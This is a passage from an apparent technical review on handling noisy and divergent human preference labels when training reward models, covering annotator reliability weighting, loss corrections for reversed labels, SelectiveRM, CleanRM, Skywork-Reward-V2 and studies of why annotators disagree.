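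They also weighted each remaining pair in training according to how strongly the reliable annotators agreed about it. In the version they tested most, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and an evenly split pair gets 0.50.

This second step partly undoes the first, which gave response A a 0.8 probability of being better. It counts each vote in proportion to the annotator's reliability, so Ana's vote counts for 0.9 and Ben's and Chloe's for 0.6 each. Response A therefore gets only 43% of the weighted vote, and the pair gets a weight of 0.51, close to the minimum.

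The noise in these experiments occurred naturally. One dataset, MultiPref, has 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators, some of them experts. There were no verified labels, so Huang and colleagues judged the method by the trained models' win rates against GPT-4 models on two automatic benchmarks. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B trained on MultiPref with DPO. The AlpacaEval figures are corrected for response length.

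| Version | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 30.3% | 36.9% |
| All annotators count equally | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| The same, without the pairs that annotators were least confident about | 36.1% | 45.2% |
| Agreement weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Reliability estimates only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both | 38.3% | 46.6% |

The full method raised the score in 32 of 36 comparisons, which covered two language models, two datasets, three training methods and three measures. Huang and colleagues report that 15 of these gains were statistically significant, and ten of the 15 came with the training method SimPO. Some of SimPO's gains were recoveries from failed training. When Llama was trained with SimPO on HelpSteer2, for example, the full method raised its Arena-Hard win rate from 6.1% to 26.1%, but the model had scored 36.9% before any preference training.

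Much of the benefit may come from discarding data. With equal votes, 12% of the MultiPref pairs were ties, compared with 29% with reliability estimates, so training used fewer and probably clearer pairs. Removing the least confident pairs helped less, but a better control would discard the same number of pairs based on how evenly the annotators split.

There are reasons for some caution about the reliability scores. Huang and colleagues traced the lowest ones to annotators who had labelled very few pairs. The tables also contain no term for the difficulty of the comparisons, although Huang and colleagues say the scores allow for it. An annotator who happened to get pairs that were harder to tell apart will therefore tend to look less reliable.

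For HelpSteer2, the researchers didn't know who had given each label, so they used its position in the response's list of labels as a stand-in for the annotator. They took differences between positions, such as larger gaps between the two responses in the fourth and fifth positions, as a sign that position captured something real about the annotators. But HelpSteer2 added a fourth and fifth annotator only for responses on which the first three disagreed strongly. If the list follows the order of collection, the fourth and fifth positions contain labels only for those responses, so the larger gaps may come from the responses rather than the annotators.

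### Reversing an annotator's labels

An annotator who is right 10% of the time is as informative as one who is right 90% of the time, provided developers know to reverse the labels. This could happen when a task asks for the more harmful response and someone consistently picks the less harmful one. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, propose a method that learns to make this correction while it trains the reward model. They give annotator k a trust value α_k and insert it into the Bradley–Terry formula:

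P(annotator k prefers A) = 1 / (1 + e^−α_k(r(A) − r(B)))

If response A's reward is two points higher than response B's, an annotator with a trust value of 1 has an 88% probability of preferring A. With a trust value of 0, the probability is 50%, so the annotator's labels have no influence on the rewards. With a value of −1, it is 12%, so a vote for B counts as evidence for A. In this model, unlike the basic Dawid–Skene model, annotators also make fewer mistakes when one response is much better.

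Annotators don't need to label the same pairs, because their labels all train one reward model. This is useful for datasets with one label per comparison, as long as the dataset records who gave each label.

The method has the same two solutions as the agreement equations, because reversing every reward and every trust value leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. To choose between them, Hosseini and colleagues start with equal trust and all rewards at zero, so that the first training step works much like a majority vote.

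Tests of the method used simulated annotators, with artificial errors and a known reward function as the truth. When three annotators were reliable and one reversed its labels, the method found the right direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable annotator and three reversed ones, it found the wrong direction every time. In a larger test with ten annotators, it found the right direction about 99% of the time when reliable annotators outnumbered reversed ones. The method gave little weight to simulated annotators who reversed only some of their labels.

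Hosseini and colleagues also trained simulated robots with the method, and it beat ordinary training when one of four simulated annotators gave reversed labels. None of these tests involved people or language models. Real annotators are unlikely to be wrong about everything. Someone who is wrong about boiling eggs but right about most other subjects will get a positive trust value, and the reward model will learn the mistake about eggs along with the correct judgments.

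### Correcting the loss for a known error rate

Another approach needs no information about annotators. Suppose developers know that a share e of the preference labels are reversed at random. They can replace the usual loss with:

corrected loss = [(1 − e) × loss on the recorded order − e × loss on the reversed order] / (1 − 2e)

Robust DPO, for example, adapts the DPO loss to randomly reversed preference labels. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) derives a more general version for good-or-bad labels, which allows labels to have different error rates for good and bad responses.

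The corrected loss is unbiased, which means that on average it equals the loss that correct labels would have given. Let a be the loss on the correct order and b the loss on the wrong one. The recorded order is correct with probability 1 − e and wrong with probability e, so the average is:

{(1 − e) × [(1 − e)a − eb] + e × [(1 − e)b − ea]} / (1 − 2e)

The terms containing b cancel. What remains is a × [(1 − e)² − e²] / (1 − 2e), which equals a.

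The correction changes how strongly each label pulls on the reward model. In an earlier example, the model already scored response A two points above B, and it took about seven labels for A to offset one for B. With an error rate of 16%, the corrected loss adds 0.24 to the pull of every label, which raises it from 0.12 to 0.35 for a label favoring A and from 0.88 to 1.12 for a label favoring B. It now takes only about three correct labels for A to offset one wrong label for B.

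The price is greater sensitivity to individual labels, which grows quickly as e approaches 0.5:

| Error rate | Weight on the recorded order | Weight subtracted for the reversed order |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.13 | 0.13 |
| 30% | 1.75 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 45% | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 49% | 25.5 | 24.5 |

When 45% of labels are wrong, the correction multiplies the difference between a correct label's effect on the loss and a wrong label's by ten. The corrected loss is still right on average, but developers need far more labels before the fluctuations cancel. When 50% are wrong, the labels carry no information and the formula divides by zero.

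A large reward model can also memorise wrong labels despite the correction. With the Bradley–Terry formula, the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss minus e / (1 − 2e) times the reward gap in favour of the recorded response. The model can therefore keep lowering the loss by widening that gap, even when the label is wrong. Similar pairs with correct labels can counteract this, but not if the model memorises each label separately.

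Developers also have to assume that all pairs have the same error rate, which is rarely true. Agreement among the OpenAI researchers in the summarisation project implied error rates of about 11% on the easiest comparisons and 23% on the hardest. If developers use 17% for everything, training in effect puts these weights on the correct and wrong orders:

| Actual error rate | Weight on the correct order | Weight on the wrong order |
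|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1.09 | −0.09 |
| 17% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 23% | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The errors for easy and hard comparisons are small. In the last row, 70% of annotators prefer the false explanation of why eggs cook slowly in the mountains. The correction makes this shared mistake worse, because ordinary training would put a weight of only 0.70 on the wrong order.

### SelectiveRM and CleanRM

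Two methods from overlapping groups of researchers try to account for error rates that vary by item. Both work with single responses labelled good or bad, not with pairs of responses.

Pan and colleagues introduced SelectiveRM, which leaves out labels that conflict with those of similar responses. At each training step, it matches labelled responses with the reward model's current predictions. A match is good if the two texts are similar and the label is close to the prediction. The method looks for the best set of matches but has to match only part of the data, say 80%, and the remaining labels have no effect on that step.

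If annotators label nine of ten near-identical correct explanations of the egg question as good and one as bad, the reward model will predict that all ten are good. The bad label disagrees with that prediction, so the method will probably leave it out. But if nine annotators labelled a false explanation as good and one labelled it as bad, the method would drop the correct label. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that SelectiveRM depends on correct labels being more consistent than wrong ones.

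Developers also have to choose how much data to leave out. In the experiments, the best share to keep was about one minus the noise rate, so developers need a rough idea of how many labels are wrong.

CleanRM uses a small set of verified labels to estimate where the errors are. A separate network reads each response x and predicts two rates: μ(x), the probability that annotators would label it bad if it were good, and ν(x), the probability that they would label it good if it were bad. The method uses these to convert the recorded label r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, into an estimate of the correct one:

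estimated label = (r − ν(x)) / (1 − μ(x) − ν(x))

If μ is 0.1 and ν is 0.3, a recorded 1 becomes 1.17 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.5. Neither value is a possible label, but their average for a response equals its true label. A bad response, whose true label is 0, gets a recorded 1 in 30% of cases, so its average is 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0. A good response, whose true label is 1, gets a recorded 1 in 90% of cases, so its average is 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1.

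Training adjusts the two rates until the estimated labels resemble the verified labels of similar responses. The reward model then learns from the noisy labels through a version of the corrected loss that uses each response's own rates. The proof that this loss is unbiased assumes that the estimated rates are correct.

CleanRM could in principle correct a mistake that most annotators share, which SelectiveRM can't do. For the egg question, it would need verified labels for false explanations of cooking at altitude, or for responses that the network treats as similar, because verified labels for other kinds of text wouldn't show that annotators were wrong about this one.

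### Tests with artificial noise

Both groups tested their methods by reversing some of the training labels in the HelpSteer, UltraFeedback and PKU-SafeRLHF datasets. The noise was therefore artificial, and they treated the original labels as correct. The reward models were small networks on top of an existing one.

For CleanRM, Pan and colleagues reserved 5% of the original training labels as the verified set. They trained a reward model on the original labels and used its predictions to decide how likely each remaining label was to be reversed. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the test labels that a model predicts. A model with an R² of 0 predicts no better than always guessing the average, and a negative R² means it does worse.

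| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.19 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Corrected loss with one error rate | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| SelectiveRM | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.77 |
| TrainRef, the best rival | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| CleanRM | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.80 |

Using one error rate for all responses helped, but using separate rates helped much more, as we would expect, since the researchers made the noise vary between responses. CleanRM had the best R² on all three datasets, but several of the 20 rival methods had a lower average absolute error on each dataset.

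SelectiveRM performed nearly as well as TrainRef without the verified labels that TrainRef needs. In the SelectiveRM paper's own tests, which reversed labels in a different way, the method raised R² from 0.09 to 0.31 on HelpSteer, from 0.40 to 0.46 on UltraFeedback and from 0.64 to 0.77 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Leaving out labels mattered more than considering how similar the texts were. On HelpSteer, R² was 0.28 when the method only left out labels and 0.26 when it only considered similarity.

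A larger language model didn't make up for noisy labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with ordinary training reached an R² of 0.67, while an 8-billion-parameter one with CleanRM reached 0.78. Language models trained with CleanRM's rewards also did better. Qwen3-8B's safety score on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, was 0.79 with CleanRM and 0.67 with ordinary training. SelectiveRM's gain on HarmBench was smaller, at 0.01 to 0.02, but it was tested with different language models and noise.

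The experiments don't measure the full damage from noise, because the main comparisons don't include a reward model trained on the unaltered labels. If such a model reached an R² of 0.40 on HelpSteer, CleanRM would have repaired most of the damage, but if it reached 0.80, CleanRM would have repaired much less. The comparisons also omit a model trained only on the verified labels, which is the simplest way to use them. The verified 5% of HelpSteer is well over a thousand responses, which may be enough to train a small network on top of an existing reward model.

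Earlier studies did include a comparison with unaltered labels. Guan and colleagues' digit classifier and Afsharrad and colleagues' reward models both performed well with moderate amounts of random error. In these two studies and in the tests of SelectiveRM and CleanRM, the researchers chose the rule for adding errors. The results can therefore show whether a method handles that kind of error, but not how common it is among annotators.

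Using the original labels as truth also means that the test can reward mistakes the annotators share. If HelpSteer's annotators gave high scores to fluent but false explanations, the test labels contain the same mistake, and a reward model scores higher by repeating it. Pan and colleagues justify using these labels by citing Cleanlab's low noise estimates for the datasets, but those estimates don't rule out shared mistakes. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so on that dataset the methods recover GPT-4's judgements rather than people's.

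CleanRM seems to need few verified labels. On UltraFeedback, its results stopped improving once it used about 60% of the reserved set, or 3% of the training data. Extra verified labels made almost no difference when 5% of the labels were reversed, but they made a clear difference when 15% were. In a real project, though, experts would have to produce the verified labels, and they would make some mistakes.

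### Gold and silver labels in Skywork-Reward-V2

The largest project of this kind combines verified human labels with the judgements of other models. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs with naturally occurring noise from public datasets and selected 26 million to train reward models.

One method started with about a million pairs of responses. People checked some of them under a strict protocol to produce "gold" labels, and language models labelled the rest to produce "silver" ones. The prompt for each silver label included similar pairs with gold labels as examples, and the label combined the judgments of several models.

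The researchers trained a reward model on the silver labels and tested it on the gold ones. For each gold pair that the reward model got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar unchecked pairs for labelling. For pairs it got right, they retrieved fewer when its confidence was higher, such as four at 60% and one at 90%. They repeated this cycle eight times, so most of the effort went into the kinds of pairs that the reward model got wrong or predicted with low confidence.

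The second stage covered the remaining millions of pairs without human involvement. The researchers kept a pair if the reward model agreed with its existing label, and otherwise had language models judge it again. They also trained a second reward model on the gold labels alone, and selected pairs whose labels agreed with this model and at least one other judge (the first reward model or the language models).

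The final 8-billion-parameter reward model averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model, almost nine times as large, averaged 73.8. The scores treat the benchmarks' own labels as correct. Some of these labels record objectively correct answers, so the test is less circular than Yeh and colleagues' test of their cleaning rule, which used another reward model as the judge. On PPE Correctness, one of the benchmarks with objectively correct answers, the score rose from 64.4 to 83.4.

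In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million unselected pairs did not improve the starting model, but adding selected pairs did. Liu and colleagues also added discarded pairs that had failed the checks, with the preferred response switched. This raised the average benchmark score from 85.8 to 88.6, so many of those public labels must have been wrong, at least by the standards of the benchmarks.

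The first stage depended on human labels. In a smaller experiment, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while filtering them with human labels raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar gold examples improved their filtering by 0.9 points. A developer who only asks a language model to clean a dataset may gain very little.

Another experiment tested what the human annotators needed. The same people labelled three similar sets of pairs with different amounts of help:

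| What the annotators had | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (the starting model) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and both responses | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for judging the pair | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and other tools | 74.2 |

Before relabelling, the three sets gave results within 0.6 points of one another, so the first gain could be due to chance, as perhaps could the difference between the first two kinds of help. The gain from tools is larger. The protocol required annotators to search for evidence when a task involved facts, such as why eggs cook slowly in the mountains, and to have an AI model run the code when a task involved programming.

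This is some of the best evidence that annotators' lack of knowledge damages reward models, and that developers can reduce the damage without hiring specialists. It doesn't separate the effect of knowledge from that of effort, because the protocol both gave annotators the tools and required them to check. The labels are also not purely human, although the annotators had to make the final decision.

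In the second stage, if the public label and the reward model both favour a fluent but false response, the pair can stay in the dataset without further checks. The gold labels can prevent this only if people have verified enough similar pairs for the reward model to learn that the response is wrong.

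## When disagreement is not error

Most of these methods treat a label that differs from the others as a likely mistake. That is reasonable when an annotator believes that cold air chills an eggshell. But two annotators who both know the physics can still disagree. One may prefer response A because it answers the question in two sentences, while the other prefers a correct three-paragraph answer because she wants to know how pressure affects boiling. If the guidelines don't specify how long an answer should be, neither label is an error, and a model that replaces both with one prediction removes a real difference in what people prefer.

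### Why annotators disagree

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each pair of responses. For HelpSteer2, the researchers used all the individual ratings, including those for samples NVIDIA had dropped for high disagreement. They counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different responses and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were divided.

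The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and sorted the reasons for disagreement into ten categories. A pair could have several reasons, so the percentages overlap. These are the main ones:

| Apparent reason for the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| A request with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
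| Taste, for example in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Two refusals that take different approaches | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes, not annotators' errors. Their categories can't fully support this, because none of them is for annotators' errors. The last row counts mistakes in the responses, which some annotators may have missed or thought unimportant. A disagreement caused by a misclick would have to go under another category, and the one for length would nearly always fit, because almost any two responses differ in length. The researchers also inferred the reasons for disagreement from the texts without asking the annotators, and they agreed with one another only moderately (kappa of 0.58 and 0.59).

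Still, Yeh and colleagues' audit did include a category for mislabelling, which explained almost none of the disagreements among their new annotators. Together, the two studies are good evidence that much disagreement would remain even if every annotator were careful.

### One score for a divided crowd

A reward model should ideally give two responses similar rewards when people are split between them. Zhang and colleagues tested this by training reward models on each dataset and measuring the gap between the two rewards on 500 held-out pairs. One model learned to predict HelpSteer2 scores after the researchers had combined each response's ratings into a single label:

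| Annotators' view of the pair | Average gap in reward |
|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 1.57 |
| Strong preferences in both directions | 1.34 |
| All divided pairs | 1.22 |
| Agreed on a tie | 0.86 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the gaps for divided pairs as similar to those for agreed ones. This slightly overstates the similarity for this model, since the gap of 1.22 is about halfway between the gaps for a tie and an agreed win. But the gap was larger for the pairs that split annotators most sharply, when it should have been smaller.

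Training on every annotator's label didn't solve the problem. The average gap fell from 1.57 to 0.68 for agreed winners, but it also fell from 0.86 to 0.34 for agreed ties, so the model was scoring paired responses closer together in general. The researchers also tried using a small gap as a sign that annotators were strongly divided over a pair. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen divided pair has a smaller gap than a randomly chosen undivided one. The models trained on every label got between 0.44 and 0.49, below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

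In principle, a Bradley–Terry model that learns from every label should predict 50% for an evenly split pair and give both responses the same reward. To do so, it has to recognise from the text which pairs will split people, which these reward models had not learned to do in practice.

A more basic limitation is that a predictor that returns a single score can't show how raters disagree. Suppose half of a crowd gives response A a 4 because it is short and correct, and the other half gives it a 2 because it explains too little. The average is 3, the same as for a bland response that everyone gives a 3. If the predictor instead returns the most probable score, and 55% of people give the response a 4, the label is 4 and the ratings of the other 45% are lost. A language model trained on such labels will write short answers for everyone, including people who want more explanation.

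Keeping all the probabilities that SteerLM's predictor computes, instead of only the top score, would preserve less of the disagreement between raters than it seems, because the Open Assistant labels were already averages. If a crowd is evenly split between scores of 4 and 2, the average of three ratings is 3.33 or 2.67 in 75% of cases. A predictor trained on these averages would assign most of the probability to a middle score that nobody gave.

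### Predicting the distribution

Zhang and colleagues propose reward models that predict how much people will differ. One predicts an average μ and a standard deviation σ for each response's reward. The difference between two rewards then has its own distribution:

- average = μ_A − μ_B
- variance = σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B

The correlation ρ accounts for annotators' tendency to score similar responses alike. A score difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, a difference beyond 1.5 in either direction counts as a strong preference, and anything in between counts as a slight preference. Training adjusts the predictions until the probabilities of these labels match the annotators' choices.

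When two responses have the same average reward, an ordinary reward model gives a gap of zero, however much the difference in reward varies between annotators. If that difference has a standard deviation of 0.5, about 68% of annotators should call a tie and almost nobody should have a strong preference. If the standard deviation is 2, only 20% should call a tie, while 23% should strongly prefer A and 23% should strongly prefer B.

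A second version is a classifier that predicts the share of annotators who will give a response each of the five scores. It classifies a response as divisive if it predicts many of both the lowest and the highest scores.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC for strongly divided pairs, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC for strongly divided pairs, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.46 | 68.3% | 0.48 |
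| Bradley–Terry, every label | 64.8% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 0.49 |
| Average and standard deviation | 66.4% | 0.62 | 68.4% | 0.58 |
| Classifier for the five scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.65 |

Predicting the average and standard deviation did not reduce accuracy, and the classifier lost only a little. But a model with an AUROC of 0.65 is not reliable enough to decide whether annotators are divided on any particular pair. It is more useful for choosing which items to send to more annotators.

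Evaluations that use a language model as the judge have the same weakness as reward models. When Zhang and colleagues asked a language model to judge MultiPref pairs, it picked a winner in 73.8% of the divided pairs and 73.1% of the agreed ones. In divided pairs where one response complied with a request and the other refused, it preferred the response that complied 68% of the time and the refusal 18% of the time. If a developer trains a model to refuse whenever a sizeable minority would want it to, the model could therefore get a lower score for behaving as intended.

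### Annotators who contradict themselves

Keeping every disagreement would also be a mistake, because some labels don't express a view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw on survey research such as Philip Converse's 1964 study, in which people's answers to the same political questions at different times were only weakly related. People with no opinion often answer anyway to be cooperative, or form an opinion on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind.

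Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in PRISM, the dataset that Raj used, and in PluriHarms, where 100 annotators scored how harmful prompts were, also from 0 to 100. They called annotators inconsistent if they scored two very similar items at least 15 points apart. This happened in 36% of the PluriHarms comparisons. For PRISM, it happened in 20% of comparisons in the main analysis and 55% in an appendix analysis that included far more pairs, so the overall rate is uncertain.

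In 44 of the PRISM cases, the same person scored the same response by the same model to the same prompt more than once. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to "Hi there! How can I help you today?" as a reply to "Hello". The researchers attributed 57% of these cases to the annotator having no real preference and 32% to preferences formed on the spot. For instance, someone gave scores of 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Another 9% looked like carelessness, such as a score of 91 for a response that only repeated the prompt.

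These percentages describe 44 cases that the researchers selected for being inconsistent, so they don't show how common each problem is. The classification also relied on judging whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that every greeting fell into the "no preference" group. The matching also didn't cover the rest of the conversation, which could legitimately affect a score.

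For PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues compared differently worded prompts that they considered equivalent. In one pair, about finding weaknesses in software, the average harm scores were almost the same (48.2 and 49.3), although 22% of annotators scored the two prompts more than 30 points apart. Those differences went in both directions and cancelled, as random errors do. In another pair, about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, the averages were 79.6 and 64.7, and more ratings of the same prompts wouldn't remove that gap. Either the wording swayed many annotators in the same way, or they saw a difference in danger that the researchers didn't.

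### What a consistency filter removes

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out the more inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average score by more than 13 points out of 100.

The more consistent half of the annotators gave scores 13.19 points higher on average than the less consistent half. If both halves supplied about the same number of scores, dropping the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about 6.6 points, half the difference.

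To reach a verdict on each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and called the prompt harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The researchers don't show how the 18.6% follows from these counts.

The filter measures how much an annotator's scores vary across different prompts on the same theme, such as privacy or self-harm, rather than across repeated items. It then divides this by the variation in random sets of the annotator's scores. A lower ratio counts as more consistent.

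Suppose a theme contains five prompts that range from mild to very dangerous. A strict annotator gives all five a score of 100. A lenient one gives 100 to the two worst and 0 to the rest. Their ratings differ only because they have different thresholds, and both would give the same scores if asked again. But the strict annotator's scores don't vary within the theme, so her ratio is 0 and the filter would keep her. If 20% of the lenient annotator's scores across all themes are 100 and the rest are 0, his ratio is about 1.9 and the filter would remove him.

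This could explain part of the strong negative correlation (−0.65) that Ghafouri and colleagues found between inconsistency and harm scores. They interpret it as a bias towards leniency among people with unstable views, which is also possible. Repeating the same prompts would help decide between the two explanations.

The "Hello" ratings are a good argument for removing some labels, since a reward model would learn nothing about greetings from scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same one. But the harm ratings show that a filter for careless annotators can also select for strict ones. Developers who use such a filter in effect adopt a stricter definition of harm, even if they only meant to clean the data. They can check for this by comparing the average scores of the annotators they keep and those they remove. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

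### Three views of a strict annotator

The right response to a stable difference depends on why developers asked people for ratings. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible roles for annotators: extending the designers' own judgement, supplying evidence, or exercising authority.

The strict annotator described earlier gives a 3 to response D, a correct explanation of the egg question, when a typical reader of the guidelines would give it a 4.

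If annotators are there to extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time for, her 3 is wrong because it departs from the designers' standard. The designers can change it to a 4, retrain her or stop using her ratings. Coyne puts InstructGPT in this category because Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. SteerLM's predictor only partly serves this purpose, because it would move her score towards the crowd's standard rather than the designers'.

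How developers should use a rating depends on what they want to measure. If they want to know whether D is accurate, an annotator's 3 might mean that she noticed a flaw, and they should give it more weight if she knows physics. Her expertise is irrelevant if they want to know what the public thinks of D. She is one of the people who would withhold full marks, so raising her score would make that group look smaller than it is.

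If annotators have authority, their verdict gives developers a reason to act even when the developers disagree with it, so her rating of 3 may count as it stands. But Coyne doesn't think a lone annotator has this authority. It requires a random or representative group, and probably the designers' agreement to be bound by the group's verdict. Her 3 would then be one vote among many. Nobody would be entitled to correct it, but the other annotators could outvote her. Open Assistant's volunteers were self-selected and a few of them supplied much of the data, so a prediction of their majority view has little claim to authority.

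Coyne argues that developers can't combine the first role with the third. A company that drops annotators for disagreeing with its researchers shouldn't present the remaining labels as the public's view. He also suggests that vague instructions may partly explain low agreement. When annotators are asked whether a response is "helpful, truthful, and harmless", some may apply the company's policy, others their own values, and others what they think most people believe.

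### When to use a single standard

A single standard is easiest to justify for factual questions. If 70% of annotators prefer a false explanation of why eggs cook slowly in the mountains, keeping the full distribution of labels preserves a misconception rather than a perspective that a model ought to represent.

A published rubric is another good reason. When it says what earns a 4, people who use the scores rely on a 4 meaning the same thing throughout the dataset. Someone who asks a SteerLM model for a quality of 9 needs the same consistency.

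But a rubric can also produce agreement by defining the question badly. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) recounts how researchers sorted television programmes by how violent they were. Because the researchers concentrated on agreement, they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would share that judgement, even if trained annotators could reproduce it reliably.

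Kraus and Kroll suggest using the type of task to decide whether disagreement is error. When the answer is something anyone can observe, such as how often a name appears in a document, disagreement means somebody made a mistake. Other tasks have clear definitions but ambiguous items, such as a blurred photograph, so some disagreement is reasonable. For a third type, such as recognising sexist language, people must draw on their own experience and beliefs, and no single correct label exists. Even then, Kraus and Kroll warn against keeping every label, because people make careless mistakes on subjective tasks too.

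When people rate risk, a single label can hide the fact that a minority considers a response dangerous. Suppose 70 people give a piece of medical advice a harm score of 10 and 30 people give it 90. The average is 34, and the majority considers the advice safe. A developer may still want the model to avoid advice that three in ten people consider dangerous, but can only make that choice if the data include the minority's ratings.

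Tone is less clear-cut, since people differ over whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and no fact settles it. Coyne would mostly leave this to the company, which has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds, though annotators might supply evidence of what customers like. He would treat offensiveness as a question about the community's standards and let a representative group decide politically controversial questions.

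He therefore recommends different procedures for different qualities. SteerLM's format would suit this well because it already has a score for each attribute. Developers could predict one score for correctness and a distribution for humour or toxicity. They would still have to decide how to weigh the attributes when they conflict.

Estimating a distribution also takes more labels. If people are evenly split, three annotators will all choose the same response 25% of the time, and the item will look unanimous. To choose between two filters for a company's chatbot, Kraus and Kroll collected about 16 answers to each of 50 questions. Even with 16 answers, the margin of error for an evenly split question is about 25 percentage points. Developers can hardly afford that many labels per item for a whole training set, but they could collect them for a test set and compare the predicted distributions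 with the observed ones.

### Telling error from difference

Three tests can help to show what is behind a label that departs from the others:

| Cause | Asking again | Asking for a reason | Checking the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A slip or no real opinion | The answer often changes | The reason is vague or doesn't fit the choice | Helps only if the question is factual |
| A misconception | The answer stays the same | The reason may contain the false belief | Exposes the mistake |
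| A different reading of the task | The answer stays the same | The reason may show the reading | Finds nothing wrong |
| Different tastes or values | The answer usually stays the same | The reason names what the person prefers | Finds nothing wrong |

Asking the same person again shows which differences between raters are stable. The agreement figures for comparisons in the 2018 translation study (0.51 for the same rater, 0.24 between raters) suggest that about a quarter of the variation in answers was common to all raters, another quarter was stable but personal, and half was random error that changed when the same person answered again. If the stable personal differences were matters of taste, a denoising model would wrongly remove them along with the random error.

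Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 500 extra ratings add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They also say that each annotator needs at least 15 to 20 repeats, which is harder to arrange. HelpSteer2's annotators handled about 75 items each, so 15 repeats would add 20% to the work. Fifteen repeats are also too few to estimate an annotator's consistency precisely. If an annotator gives the same answer 80% of the time, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points.

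An unstable answer can still be informative. Someone who would choose response A on 75% of occasions has a real, if weak, preference, yet gives the same answer twice only 62.5% of the time. Annotators can also be consistently wrong. One who believes that cold air chills the egg will say so every time, and one who takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will apply that reading consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing 10 to 20 annotators to find such differences in interpretation.

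Annotators' reasons for their ratings can reveal both errors and differences in preference. "It explains how the mountain air cools the shell" is a checkable claim, while "I wanted a shorter answer" is a preference. But people may make up a plausible reason after choosing, especially if they had no clear preference. Reasons also share the limits of Wadhwa and colleagues' explanations, such as omitting any error the annotator didn't notice.

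Checking the facts is the most decisive test where it applies, but it can't settle how much a mistake matters. Two annotators may agree that an explanation is right about air pressure but gives a boiling point two degrees too high, yet one deducts one point and the other deducts three. Unless the guidelines specify how many points to deduct for such a mistake, more fact-checking won't show which annotator is wrong.
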